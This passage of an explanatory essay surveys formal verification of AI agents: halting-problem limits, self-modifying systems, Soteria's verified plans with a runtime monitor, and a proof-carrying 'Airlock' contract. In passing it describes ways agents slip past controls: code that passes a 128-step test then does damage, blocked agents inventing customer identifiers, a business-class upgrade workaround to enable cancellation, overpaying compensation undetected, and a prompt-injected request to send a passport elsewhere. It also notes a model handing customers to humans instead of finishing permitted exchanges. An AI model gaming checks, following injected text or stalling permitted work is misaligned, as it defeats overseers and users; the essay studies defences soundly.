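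An ordinary neural network, for example, always finishes because it has a finite number of layers and each does a fixed amount of arithmetic. If the input has L bits, a verifier could try all 2ᴸ inputs and run the judge on each output, which makes the question "decidable, though untractable". An email of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible versions. A method that needs less computation is to run the judge while the model is in use and replace any output that fails with a harmless one that passes.

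Agents complicate this because they run the network in a loop, and nothing guarantees that the loop ends. Melo and colleagues would add a counter or a similar mechanism that forces the system into a final state after a limited number of steps. They suggest the final states should be few enough, perhaps 32, for human specialists to examine each one.

Forcing an agent to halt isn't enough, because its inputs need a limit too, as they have in the neural network example. For example, an agent could receive an invoice numbered n, run Q for n steps, and pay the fraudster if Q has halted by then. This agent finishes every job, but if invoice numbers have no upper limit, whether it ever pays the fraudster still depends on whether Q halts.

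The designers must also choose a property that still holds when parts are combined. If every part limits each payment to €500, any combination of parts does too, but forty €500 payments would empty the firm's €20,000 account. To keep at least €1,000 in the account, the parts must check the balance. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that making alignment decidable does not make a model aligned, and that the main practical difficulty is writing the judge function.

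### Does the problem return in finite systems?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that restricting AI to finite machines only moves the problem. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list all the sentences of first-order logic (the standard logic of "for every" and "there is") that hold in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as the states of a computer and the steps that connect them.

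The proof again uses the halting problem. For any program Q, we can write a sentence that describes a complete run of Q from start to halt. Some finite structure fits this description exactly when Q halts. A verifier that could determine whether any safety rule holds in every finite hardware configuration would therefore solve the halting problem.

But the firm doesn't need a certificate for every finite configuration, because its agent runs on one server. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can decide whether a specific finite structure is safe, but replies that an agent able to rewrite itself may end up in a configuration nobody has examined. This worry is reasonable, but Trakhtenbrot's theorem doesn't support it for an agent that stays on its server. The theorem applies only if the structures can be of any size, and a server with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, however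 often the agent rewrites itself. That limit no longer holds if the agent can rent more servers, which is a good reason to enforce a rule against renting them.

For a single finite system, the obstacle is computing time. Gumbau Mezquita argues that checking such a system can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows as a fixed power of the input's length. He derives a trilemma: no verifier for sufficiently expressive specifications can be sound, complete and fast. This limit holds if PSPACE-hard problems have no fast solution, as is usually assumed. However, it applies to the worst cases, and a designer can still give up completeness.

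### Systems that rewrite themselves

The second half of Gumbau Mezquita's argument is about agents that modify themselves. He models self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its next version. If the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and meets some technical conditions, then no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its next version will have the same safety status. This is Rice's theorem applied to the property of keeping the same safety status. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute, and that such systems are no longer general.

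Suppose an agent must submit a proof that its next version is safe, and a fixed, sound checker installs that version only if the proof is correct, and otherwise keeps the old one. If the first version is safe, every later version is safe too, by induction. This rule never turns a safe program into an unsafe one, so the theorem does not apply to it. The agent can still keep changing. For example, it could learn a new invoice format every week and prove each time that the balance will stay above €1,000.

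Gumbau Mezquita concedes that restricting a system to a small, fixed set of modifications can take it outside his theorem, though this limits its capacity for self-improvement. He is more doubtful about proving each new version safe, because he sees no general guarantee that the re-certification step is correct. A sound checker does provide that guarantee for any change it approves. But it may not approve every good change, so an agent's progress may slow or stop when it can't find the proofs.

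The checker must stay outside the agent's control. If the agent could replace it, the old checker would have to verify that the new one can be trusted. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the old checker could not fully verify even a copy of itself. People need other reasons to trust the checker, such as its small size.

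The same point applies to supervision. If a system has to supply a proof, its supervisor can be a far simpler program, like the 300-line Metamath checker. Gumbau Mezquita argues that any adequate supervisor of a general AI must itself be a general AI, which then needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. This seems right if the supervisor has to work out for itself what the system will do, but not if it only has to check a proof.

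### Can a trusted system match people?

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no system can have all three properties in their title. The result sounds alarming, but it depends on how they define the words:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. It may abstain.
- A group of people *trusts* a system if they assume it is accurate.
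- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. For a system that uses randomness, any chance above zero of solving the problem is enough.

In its simplest form, the proof assumes a system A that always finishes and judges whether programs are "well-behaved", meaning that they always halt. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program that runs A on the program's own text, then loops forever if A returns "well-behaved" and stops otherwise. An accurate A can't return "well-behaved", because that verdict would make itself false, so the program stops. People who trust A can follow this reasoning to prove that the program is well-behaved, while A has to abstain or be wrong.

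The proof is correct, but the definition of human-level reasoning is so demanding that a system fails it by missing a single problem, even one built from the system's own code to defeat it. People would fail a similar test. Suppose a program asks Alice whether it will halt, loops if she answers yes, and stops if she gives any other answer. Alice can't truthfully answer yes, but anyone watching her can see that the program will halt if she is always truthful. This doesn't show that Alice reasons worse than the people watching. A second AI system could likewise solve the problem that defeats A. Panigrahy and Sharan say they don't aim to show that human reasoning is strictly superior.

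The human proof also assumes that A is accurate. If A is inaccurate, the people who trust it may "prove" that the program halts when it loops.

An earlier version of the theorem used "safe" instead of "accurate" and "AGI" instead of "human-level reasoning". The new terms are better because an agent that never gives a wrong answer about programs could still do great harm with its actions. In verification terms, an accurate system that may abstain is a sound verifier. The theorem then implies that a sound verifier will miss some true cases, including some that are easy for outsiders. This limits the verifier's usefulness but gives no reason to distrust the cases it approves.

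### Is a finite horizon easy to check?

Halting is undecidable because there is no general way to know how long to wait. Pérez-Acle points out that if the specification covers only the next T steps, a verifier can simulate a deterministic agent for T steps and check whether it complies. The agent that waits for Q is then no longer a problem, because the simulation shows whether Q stops within T steps.

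A bolder argument is that safety over a finite horizon is also efficient to check, for any agent and environment, even when both behave randomly. "Efficient" means that a randomised program with a small probability of error can do the check in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the agent's description. "Safe" means that the probability of misbehaviour within the horizon is exactly zero. The proposed checker simulates the agent many times and records a 1 for each run with misbehaviour and a 0 for each run without. It adds random noise to protect private data, takes the average, and approves the agent if the average is below a quarter.

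A simple counterexample is an agent that draws 100 random bits and puts them into a logical formula, such as "(bit 1 or not bit 7) and (bit 2 or bit 9)", but much longer. It pays the fraudster only if the bits make the formula true. The whole run is short. The risk is zero exactly when no combination of bits makes the formula true, that is, when the formula is *unsatisfiable*. An efficient way to check for zero risk would therefore be an efficient way to check whether any such formula is unsatisfiable. It would also give efficient solutions to thousands of other hard problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

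If exactly one combination works, the risk is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 in 10³¹. Even if the checker ran a billion simulations, it would almost certainly not detect the misbehaviour, so it would approve the agent although the risk is not zero.

The argument needs an unstated assumption that there is a gap between zero and the smallest risk an unsafe agent can have. With a threshold of a quarter, the checker would usually approve an agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten. It gives the right answer if every agent's risk is either zero or well above a quarter. This is true of deterministic agents in deterministic environments, whose risk is always 0 or 1, but not in general. With a smaller gap, the checker needs more runs. If every unsafe agent misbehaved in at least 1% of runs, 299 clean simulations would be enough for 95% confidence, just as in ordinary testing. For the agent with the formula,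 it would take about 4 × 10³⁰ simulations.

Simulation can efficiently show that a risk is probably below some limit that isn't too small, provided the simulator is accurate. For many purposes that is enough. A risk of 8 in 10³¹ is negligible if the 100 bits really are random. But if they come from an email, an attacker who knows the right combination can send it. A verifier then has to consider the worst possible email, and an average over random ones is little help.

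### Choosing systems that can be verified

Omohundro responds to the halting problem by arguing that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because people can design systems that can be verified. A verifier can reject any agent that contains Q without determining whether Q halts. If Q would have run forever, the rejected agent was safe, so the verifier is incomplete but still sound.

This is already normal practice. The Linux operating system's eBPF verifier allows small programs to run inside the system's core only if it can prove them safe. Pérez-Acle gives the general condition for such a gatekeeper to succeed. It needs a checkable list that contains every plan it must allow and no plan that breaks the rules. The list may include or omit other safe plans. The firm could require its gatekeeper to allow any program that goes down a finite list of invoices, checks each supplier and the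 balance, and then pays or skips. A checker can recognise programs of this form from their text, and all of them stop and keep the balance above €1,000.

A sound gatekeeper always fails to certify some safe plans. Pérez-Acle proves this with a plan that searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound gatekeeper can never certify this plan, so the plan never acts and is safe. The plan is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's code. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reaches the related result that no fixed formal system can certify every valid behaviour once behaviours are complex enough. It also points to a way around this limit, which is to check a proof supplied with a particular behaviour, as this can be quick.

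These theorems don't establish how many useful plans a gatekeeper rejects. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple programming language. His sound methods determined whether the program was safe in 98.2% of cases. They determined whether the output depended on a secret for only 42.6% of the programs whose true status he could establish. In a sample of 2.2 million random programs, only 1.6% were unsafe, and a test of 128 steps caught all of them. He concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical".

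Random programs are poor stand-ins for code written by a capable agent, especially one that wants to get something past the gatekeeper. Such an agent could easily write a program that behaves well for 128 steps, passes a short test, and then does damage. A sound verifier would not approve that program, which is a strong reason to prefer one to a short test.

The reply works well for the plans and code an agent writes, and for the software that carries out its actions. It works less well for the neural network that chooses those actions, because training doesn't produce networks that are easy to verify. The reply also depends on a specification that covers the harm that matters.

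### What a longer horizon costs

A time limit makes the question decidable, but not always easy. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker which is right about every plan over T steps must spend roughly T steps on some of them. The proof uses a plan that runs the checker on the plan's own text and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies, so any verdict on that plan that arrives well before the limit is wrong. He tested eight checkers, each against a plan written to defeat it, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the checker that simulated the plan for the full time was right. The other seven were wrong at every limit.

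Checking one deterministic plan takes little computation, since simulating a week of 10,080 calls takes only 10,080 simulated calls. Unpredictable results make checking harder. If each call can have two results, such as "payment accepted" and "payment refused", and the agent's next action depends on the result, then T calls can unfold in 2ᵀ ways. The table assumes a computer that checks a billion cases per second.

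| Calls | Possible runs | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | 0.001 seconds |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years |
| 120 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁹ years |

A computer a thousand times faster could practically check only ten more calls. Real tool calls are even harder to check, because a web page or an email can have far more than two versions.

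Verifiers avoid much of this growth by treating runs that lead to the same state as one case. For the €1,000 floor, only the balance matters, and it can take about 1.9 million values in whole cents between €1,000 and €20,000. That number stays the same however long the agent runs. But a long-horizon agent also keeps notes, and notes of 1,000 characters can have about 10²⁴⁰⁸ versions. If the rule depends on what the notes contain, merging cases may not help much.

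The design of the software can make a proof much easier. To show that the agent never pays an invoice twice, a verifier might have to track which of the forty invoices it has already paid, and there are 1.1 trillion possible combinations. If the software instead permanently marks each invoice before sending the money, and refuses to pay any marked invoice, the proof needs to consider only one invoice and is no longer for 4,000 invoices than for forty.

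## Can a whole plan be verified before it is carried out?

Marking each invoice before paying it is enough to prevent double payment. But many other rules concern the combined effect of several actions. To check those rules in advance, a verifier needs a *plan*, a description of the actions the agent intends to take.

The verifier also needs a *precondition* for each action, which must hold before the action, and a *postcondition*, which holds after it. For a €6,000 payment from the firm's account, the precondition is a balance of at least €7,000, and the postcondition is a balance €6,000 lower. Suppose the agent plans four such payments. The verifier starts at €20,000 and calculates balances of €14,000, €8,000 and €2,000 after the first three. The fourth payment's precondition fails, so the verifier rejects the plan. Software that checks each payment just before it is made would also stop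 the fourth, but only after the first three had gone out, and the fourth might be the most important, such as a tax bill.

Plans need branches because an agent often can't know in advance what a tool call will return. If the agent is to pay €2,000 when a supplier offers a discount and €3,000 otherwise, the verifier tracks both possible balances and checks that every later step is acceptable with either. A plan passes only if every path through it meets the specification. The proof then holds for any run in which the agent follows the plan and the tools work as described.

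### Plans as programs

Since the 1970s, AI researchers have written programs, called planners, that search for plans. Planners are complex and sometimes produce incorrect plans, and in 2020 nobody had fully verified a mainstream one. *Proof-Carrying Plans* (Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick, 2020) therefore checks each plan instead of verifying the planner. It treats the plan as a program with a machine-checkable proof, as in Necula's proof-carrying code.

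In a standard example, a robot has to put block a on top of block b. The action "pick up a" requires that the hand is empty and that block a is uncovered on the table, and it leaves the hand holding a. The action "put a on b" requires that the hand holds a and that b is uncovered. The result of the first action meets the precondition of the second, so the robot can do them in that order but not in reverse. Hill and colleagues express these conditions as *types*, the labels programming languages use to prevent errors such as adding a number to a name. The plan has the type "from state P to state Q", and Agda, a language in which checking types amounts to checking proofs, accepts it only with a valid proof.

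This strictness exposed a flaw in ordinary planning languages. If a plan moves a car from the museum to the same museum, the action has two contradictory effects, that the car is no longer at the museum and that it is at the museum. Some planners record the car as being there and others don't, depending on which effect they apply last, while Agda rejects the plan.

Checking took 10 to 42 seconds for four plans of 9 to 24 actions. The proof for the 24-action plan had nearly 900 steps, of which 838 only recorded that an action had left some fact unchanged. Hill and colleagues attribute these redundant steps to their proof-writing script and find that, without them, proofs grow in proportion to the length of the plan. They also prove that a plan with a valid proof reaches its goal, provided that executing each action changes the world exactly as its description states, so the theorem does not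 apply if the robot drops the block.

Some facts are unknown when a plan is made. *Actions You Can Handle* (Hill, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a taxi that has enough fuel for two trips until roadworks force a detour on the first. The paper adds a check while the plan is carried out, so that the taxi never starts a trip without enough fuel, but it leaves open what the taxi should do when the check fails.

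### How Soteria verifies an agent's plan

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Princeton University and the data company Snowflake, combines a verified plan with checks during the run and applies both to language models. A language model first turns a company's written policy and the descriptions of its tools into formulas. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correcting the formulas and adding missing ones. This took a few hours for each of three sets of tasks, and all tasks in a set can use the same formulas.

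For each request, the model writes a plan in a small programming language. The plan is a graph of *states*, or stages of the work. Each step from one state to the next makes at most one tool call. A *guard*, a yes-or-no condition on the data collected so far, determines which step comes next. The plan ends either in success or by stopping because the agent can't safely proceed. Standard procedures such as refunds are available as sub-plans verified in advance, so the model only has to combine them correctly.

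Soteria then uses Dafny, an automated program verifier, to check the plan before the agent calls any tool. For each state, Soteria builds a formula K that covers everything that could be true there. Dafny has to prove three things:

- **Tool contracts:** wherever the plan calls a tool under a guard g, K and g together imply the tool's precondition.
- **Progress:** each state is reachable, and at least one of its guards is true in every situation K allows, so the plan can't get stuck.
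- **Policy:** every path that reaches an end state satisfies every policy formula.

If a check fails, the model receives an explanation and tries again, up to eight times in the main experiments. If no attempt passes every check, Soteria goes ahead with the best partly verified plan.

A second safeguard is necessary even after a full proof, because a language model may not follow its own plan. In the mode He and colleagues tested, the agent sees the remaining steps as a worklist but can make other calls. Before each call, a monitor checks it together with the past calls and blocks it if the whole sequence would break a rule. The agent can then look for another route in the worklist. A stricter mode allows only the calls in a fully verified plan.

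### A cancellation that skips a check

Suppose an airline customer asks to cancel reservation RES123. In a simplified version of the airline's policy, the agent must first check that the customer has not already flown any of the flights, and may cancel only within 24 hours of booking. The model proposes this plan:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate the hours since booking.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, go to step 4. Otherwise, stop without cancelling.
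4. Cancel the reservation and finish.

The contract check can't catch the missing step, because a contract covers only a single call and its inputs. The progress check passes too, since "24 or less" and "more than 24" cover every case. The policy check fails on this formula:

∀ c: Cancel. ∃ c′: No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

The formula requires every cancellation c to come after a No-Flown check c′ on the same reservation that confirmed no flights had been flown. To test this, Soteria uses Dafny to keep an imaginary log of the calls on each path. On the path that ends in a cancellation, the Cancel log has one entry and the No-Flown log is empty, so no suitable c′ exists. On the other path nothing is cancelled, so the formula holds. Dafny rejects the plan because the formula must hold on every path. The corrected version checks for flown flights right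 after step 1.

The monitor would also have blocked this cancellation. Checking the whole plan matters more for rules about what must happen later. For example, one rule in the tests requires an agent to read back any file it writes. Blocking individual calls can't make the agent do this, but Dafny can reject any plan with a path that omits the read.

### What the tests found

He and colleagues used 207 tasks: 50 in airline customer service, 114 in retail customer service, and 43 involving files, documents and command lines from Toolathlon, a collection of longer tasks. They ran four models (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6) with Soteria, with three existing guardrail systems, and with no guardrail except the written policy. Each model tried each task once.

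*Conformance* is the share of tasks in which the agent broke none of the formalised rules. It was 100% for Soteria with every model on every set of tasks, and at most 93% for the alternatives. A task counted as a *success* if the agent also completed it. Soteria's success rate was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative. The gap was largest for Opus on the retail tasks, where the success rate was 90.4% with Soteria and 46.5% with the best alternative. Without a plan, Opus often looked up everything it needed and then passed the customer to a human instead of making the exchange.

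The advantage was less clear in a repeat of the airline tests with GPT-5.4-mini. Over five runs, with only three retries for each plan, Soteria averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec, a rival guardrail, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Toolathlon was hard for every system. Opus completed 18.6% of its tasks with Soteria. Without a guardrail, Opus completed 30.2% but broke a rule in most of those, so its success rate was 11.6%.

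He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: conformance | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
| With verification | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| With sub-plans as well | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| With the monitor as well | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

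Verifying the plan made little difference to conformance, and most of the improvement came from the monitor. This makes sense, because a proof about a plan can't stop an agent from departing from it. None of the four configurations used the monitor without a plan, so the table doesn't show how much a plan adds when there is already a monitor.

There is some reason to think a verified plan adds a lot. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which a guardrail blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. Even so, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. When blocked, they tried other unsafe routes, such as inventing customer identifiers. A verified plan at least gives a blocked agent a safe route to return to. The experiment used two small open models, so its results are not directly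 comparable with Soteria's.

### What full conformance leaves out

The monitor enforces the same formulas that define conformance, so a score of 100% mostly shows that the monitor works. He and colleagues also corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results. The final list has 98 rules, all about tool calls, so an agent can lie to a customer without breaking any of them.

Some harmful sequences of tool calls would also pass. In one test without a guardrail, an agent upgraded a customer to business class because business bookings can be cancelled, and then cancelled the booking. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy does not permit. The published formulas would still allow it if the agent charged the upgrade to a card on the customer's profile, looked up the reservation again and checked for flown flights before cancelling. Another policy sets compensation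 at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formula accepts either amount regardless of what happened, so an agent could pay $100 per passenger for every delay and still score 100%.

Most plans passed every check in the one setting for which He and colleagues give figures. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, Dafny fully verified 65 of 68 plans within eight retries, about half of them on the first attempt. Without sub-plans, it fully verified only 38 of 60. The other plans were partly verified, and only the monitor protected against violations of the rules that Dafny had not proved they would follow.

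The tasks were also very short compared with days of work. The limit was 100 steps per task, and the paper's sample runs have 2 to 12 tool calls. An agent that makes one call a minute would make 100 calls in under two hours. Dantas and colleagues, whose main search ended in May 2026, found that existing verified systems handled plans of 5 to 30 actions.

### Checking plans written in ordinary language

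Soteria's models write their plans directly in a formal language. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025), a study from the bank J.P. Morgan, starts with plans in ordinary English. A language model translates each plan into states and transitions, and its goal into a formula in temporal logic, which can express statements such as "the goal eventually holds". A program called a *model checker* then decides whether the plan is valid by searching for a run that violates the formula.

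With GPT-5 as the translator, this method classified 95.9% of plans correctly. That figure excludes the 6.9% of cases in which the model checker couldn't read the translation. Counting those as failures lowers it to about 89%. When Ramani and colleagues asked GPT-5 directly whether each plan was valid, it was right 99.6% of the time and took a third as long. The older GPT-4o was also more accurate without the model checker (80%) than with it (52%).

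The model checker can work correctly and still verify a faulty translation. Ramani and colleagues found cases in which GPT-5's translation passed verification but did not fully reflect what the plan was meant to do. A direct answer from GPT-5 carries no guarantee either, but it avoids the errors that translation can add. Soteria avoids much of the problem because it never translates the plan, and people review the translated rules once for many tasks. This is a considerable advantage for a long-running agent that writes a new plan every day, because nobody could review a translation of each one.

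### When the plan has to change

A long plan can still be easy to verify. Dantas and colleagues cite AgentProof, a tool that checks fixed workflows of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. The greater difficulty is that over several weeks suppliers change their bank details, customers change their minds and colleagues edit the files an agent is using. Unless the original plan covers all these changes, someone has to revise it.

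A plan that covers every possible course of events quickly becomes enormous, because each unpredictable event multiplies the number of courses. Merging courses that lead to the same situation reduces the plan's size. The planner also can't list events that nobody has thought of, but it can add a branch that stops and asks a person whenever something unexpected happens. This is safe if stopping is safe, but an agent that meets surprises every day will need a lot of supervision. Soteria also rejects plans that return to an earlier state, so an agent can work through a list of forty invoices but can't follow a single plan that repeats every morning indefinitely.

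The alternative is to verify each new version. Soteria already does this in customer service, where the model writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. The added time and cost seem manageable. On the airline tasks, planning took Opus a median of 2.7 seconds per turn, and the whole system cost $0.80 per task, compared with $0.32 without a guardrail. But some plans will fail verification. If an agent revised its plan once a day and each version had the same 65-in-68 chance of full verification, independently of the others, there would be only a 26% chance that all 30 plans in a month passed.

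Reusing old proofs is risky because revising a plan can also invalidate steps that were left unchanged. *REPOT* (2026) describes a method that replays a failed plan, keeps the steps before the first invalid one and has the model rewrite only the rest. This works if the earlier steps are still valid. *Work Agents* (2026) warns that when a prerequisite changes, an agent must also recheck affected results it had already confirmed. Revision can also introduce mistakes. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), formal plans lacked 2.2% of the expected steps before revision and 14.5% afterwards, even though the revised plans helped agents complete more of their subgoals. The problem with the flight cancellation was also a missing step. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) describes a safer approach, in which a system reuses a plan in a new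 situation only if a model checker verifies it again there.

Even a correct proof of a revised plan may not account for what happened under the old one, because each of Soteria's proofs starts with empty logs. Suppose Monday's plan pays invoice 17, and Tuesday's revised plan pays it again. A rule against paying twice would hold in both proofs, since each plan pays the invoice only once. The monitor checks the record of past calls, so it could still catch the second payment, but only if that record is kept from one day to the next. Marking paid invoices in the firm's own database is more reliable, because the next plan can then include the mark in its starting conditions.

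Old information causes a different problem. The cancellation formula requires an earlier check for flown flights but doesn't limit how old the check can be. An agent could check on Monday, wait for the customer to confirm, and cancel on Friday. If the customer flew on Wednesday, the cancellation would still satisfy the formula, so neither Dafny nor the monitor would reject it. This hardly matters in a conversation of a few minutes, but an agent that works for weeks needs rules about how recent its information must be.

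Dantas and colleagues list verified replanning as an open problem and suggest contracts between segments of a plan as one way to make long plans manageable. For the invoice agent, each day's plan could assume that the balance is at least €1,000 and that every paid invoice has a mark, and would have to guarantee that both conditions still hold at the end of the day. The agent could then rewrite tomorrow's plan without anyone verifying today's again. By induction, both conditions would hold for any number of days, even though each proof would cover only one day's plan.

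Rules that span several days are harder. If the firm promises every supplier an answer within two weeks, the contract has to include a list of unanswered suppliers and their deadlines for the next plan. An agent may also reach a state from which no plan can meet every rule, for example because it has promised more payments than the account can cover. Each plan therefore has to end in a state from which the next plan can still meet every rule, much as each action under Dalrymple's run-time gatekeeper has to leave the system in a state from which the backup controller can safely take over.

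## Can each action carry its own proof of safety?

Verifying a plan for each day still means writing a new proof whenever the plan changes. Another approach is to leave the plan unverified and require a proof for each tool call just before it runs. The agent can then change its plan freely, as long as it can prove that its next call is safe.

### Proof-carrying code

The approach builds on proof-carrying code, which Necula described in a 1997 paper and which Tegmark and Omohundro also use. Suppose a stranger sends a company a program and a proof that the program obeys the company's published safety policy. The company works out for itself what the proof must establish, then runs a small program to check that the proof establishes it.

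The required proof depends on the program's *weakest precondition*, the least demanding condition that must hold before the program runs for the policy to hold afterwards. If the program spends €900 and the policy forbids overdrafts, the account must contain at least €900 at the start. If the company promises a balance of at least €1,000, the proof is trivial. For a long program with many loops, finding a proof may take days, but the stranger does that work, not the company.

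### A contract for a travel agent

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, apply the same division of labour to AI agents. Necula's proofs each cover a whole program, whereas their system, PC2, requires one for every tool call. In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, which may favour the agency's interests over theirs. Both sides therefore sign a contract in a formal language, with three clauses that must hold at every instant:

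- **Budget:** the agent commits at most €2,000, including fees.
- **Passport:** the passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- **Hotels:** every hotel it books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

In symbols, the task records x must satisfy

x.spent ≤ 2000 ∧ x.discl ⊆ {consulate} ∧ ∀ (h, n, m) ∈ x.booked: x.rating(h) ≥ 7

where discl is the set of recipients who have received the passport, and (h, n, m) records a hotel, a night and an amount.

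No formula defines a good hotel, so the parties appoint an "expert", in this case an AI model with a fixed prompt that rates hotels from photos and reviews. Its first rating for a given hotel and set of evidence is binding, so the agent can't keep asking until it gets a better one.

A program called the Airlock sits between the agent and the outside world. It holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee, which the family paid in advance. The agent runs in a sandbox and can act only through five tools: rate a hotel, book a room, download mail, send the passport and claim the fee. The Airlock's software is public, and both parties can verify that the agreed version is running, so a third party can host it.

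### What the agent has to prove

Each tool has a model, D(i, s, s′), of the states s′ that can arise at any moment before a call ends, given input i and starting state s. The model has to include errors, timeouts and outside changes such as a price rise. It may include states that never occur, but it must not omit any that can.

The agent sees only part of the state. Its *view*, v, shows the task records and its messages but hides the contents of the passport. The Airlock combines the clauses C, the tool's model and the view into the statement that the agent must prove:

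For every active state s where View(s) = v and C(s) holds, there is some s′ for which D(i, s, s′) holds, and every such s′ satisfies C(s′).

A state is active while the contract is running, so the agent has to show that the clauses will hold throughout the call, whatever the hidden facts are and whatever happens during it.

The requirement that "there is some s′" rules out calls the model doesn't cover. The model contains no s′ for such a call, so "every such s′ satisfies C" is true for lack of a counterexample. Without this requirement, the agent could make the call even though nobody had proved anything about it.

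Hidden facts can make a proof impossible. If the view left out the amount already spent, the agent would have to allow for any total up to €2,000, so it could not prove that even a €1 booking was safe.

### One accepted call and one rejected call

Suppose the agent has spent nothing and the expert has given Hotel Aurora an 8. The agent asks to book the first night for up to €900. According to the tool's model, the booking either fails and commits nothing or adds at most €900 to the total. Either way, the total stays within €2,000, the rating is high enough, and the passport has not moved. The agent writes a short proof of this in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The Airlock accepts the proof and books the room.

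The agent then downloads its mail and finds a message, supposedly from the visa office, with a request to send the passport to an unfamiliar address. This is a *prompt injection*, text that a stranger plants to make an agent follow the stranger's instructions. The agent believes the message and asks to send the passport. That call could add the stranger, who is not in {consulate}, to the set of recipients. The statement to prove is therefore false, so no correct proof exists, and the Airlock refuses the call.

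The Airlock checks only what the call could do, so it doesn't have to recognise the message as hostile. It would also refuse if the agent itself had decided to sell the passport. The agent can't copy the passport into another message either, because it never receives the passport's contents. But the Airlock would not stop an injected request for something the clauses allow, such as an overpriced room in a hotel rated 7.

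The same check limits the agency's self-interest. In the paper's sample session, the agent first tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The Airlock rejects the booking because the hotel has no rating. The expert then rates the hotel 5, and the agent gets the same rating when it asks again.

Most guardrails for agents instead apply fixed rules about which calls may run. Such a rule might protect the budget by limiting each night to €600, but this would block a €900 night followed by two at €500, even though the total is only €1,900. PC2 allows that sequence because each booking keeps the total within budget. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, for the same tool models and view, no safe rule can allow a call whose required statement is false. PC2 is therefore as permissive as a safe system can be, provided the agent can find the proofs. Since no general method can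 find them all, the agent may have to forgo some safe calls.

### Keeping the clauses while the agent thinks

The world can change while the agent is writing a proof, so the Airlock repeatedly runs a control routine between calls. The routine reads the state, then waits, corrects a problem or ends the contract. Each request specifies the view it is based on and a number n, and the proof must cover every state that up to n control steps could produce. If more than n steps have passed by the time the proof is ready, the agent must start again from a newer view. A larger n gives the agent more time but also more states to cover.

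Waiting can be dangerous when costs rise by themselves. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs computing jobs in the cloud within a budget B. If b is the bill so far, r the highest rate at which it can grow and h the time needed to shut the jobs down, the clause is

b + rh ≤ B

so there is always enough money left for a shutdown. Suppose the budget is €1,000, the jobs cost up to €1 a minute, and a shutdown takes up to 10 minutes. If the control routine waits 5 minutes at a time, it may wait only while the bill is at most €985. Above that, it has to stop the jobs. Each minute of the shutdown adds at most €1 to the bill but also reduces the necessary reserve by €1, so the clause continues to hold.

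The control routine must be able to keep the clauses true from every state that satisfies them, and some obvious clauses fail this test. For example, a car one metre from a wall at 100 km/h satisfies "The car has not crashed", but no routine can keep that clause true. The clause would have to require enough distance to brake. Ciliberto and colleagues use a car to argue that it is easier to state what must hold than to work out when accelerating, braking or steering is dangerous. This is true of the travel budget but only partly true of the car, because writing a clause that the routine can preserve takes much of the same analysis.

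### The two theorems

The first theorem is about commitment. Let s(τ) be the state at time τ. If the checker, the tool models, the control routine and the Airlock all work as required, then for every agent and every sequence of requests and proofs,

C(s(τ)) holds at every time τ from the start of the contract until it closes.

The proof is by induction. The contract starts only in a state that satisfies the clauses. Each control step preserves them, and a call runs only with an accepted proof that it preserves them. So the clauses hold during every operation and at the start of the next.

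The second theorem is about completion. A contract ends in at most one of three ways. It is void if the conditions for starting it are not met, settled if the agent proves that it has reached the goal, and terminated if the control routine ends it. For a settled contract,

if settlement starts at time τ, then Goal(s(τ)) holds.

The travel contract's goal is a granted visa and a confirmed booking for each of the three nights. The agent can use the tool that claims the fee only with a proof that this goal has been met. In the sample session, its first claim fails because the visa is still pending. Once the consulate grants the visa, a second claim succeeds, and the Airlock pays the agency €300 without asking the family, so they can't refuse to pay for finished work. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the control routine ends the contract and refunds the €300.

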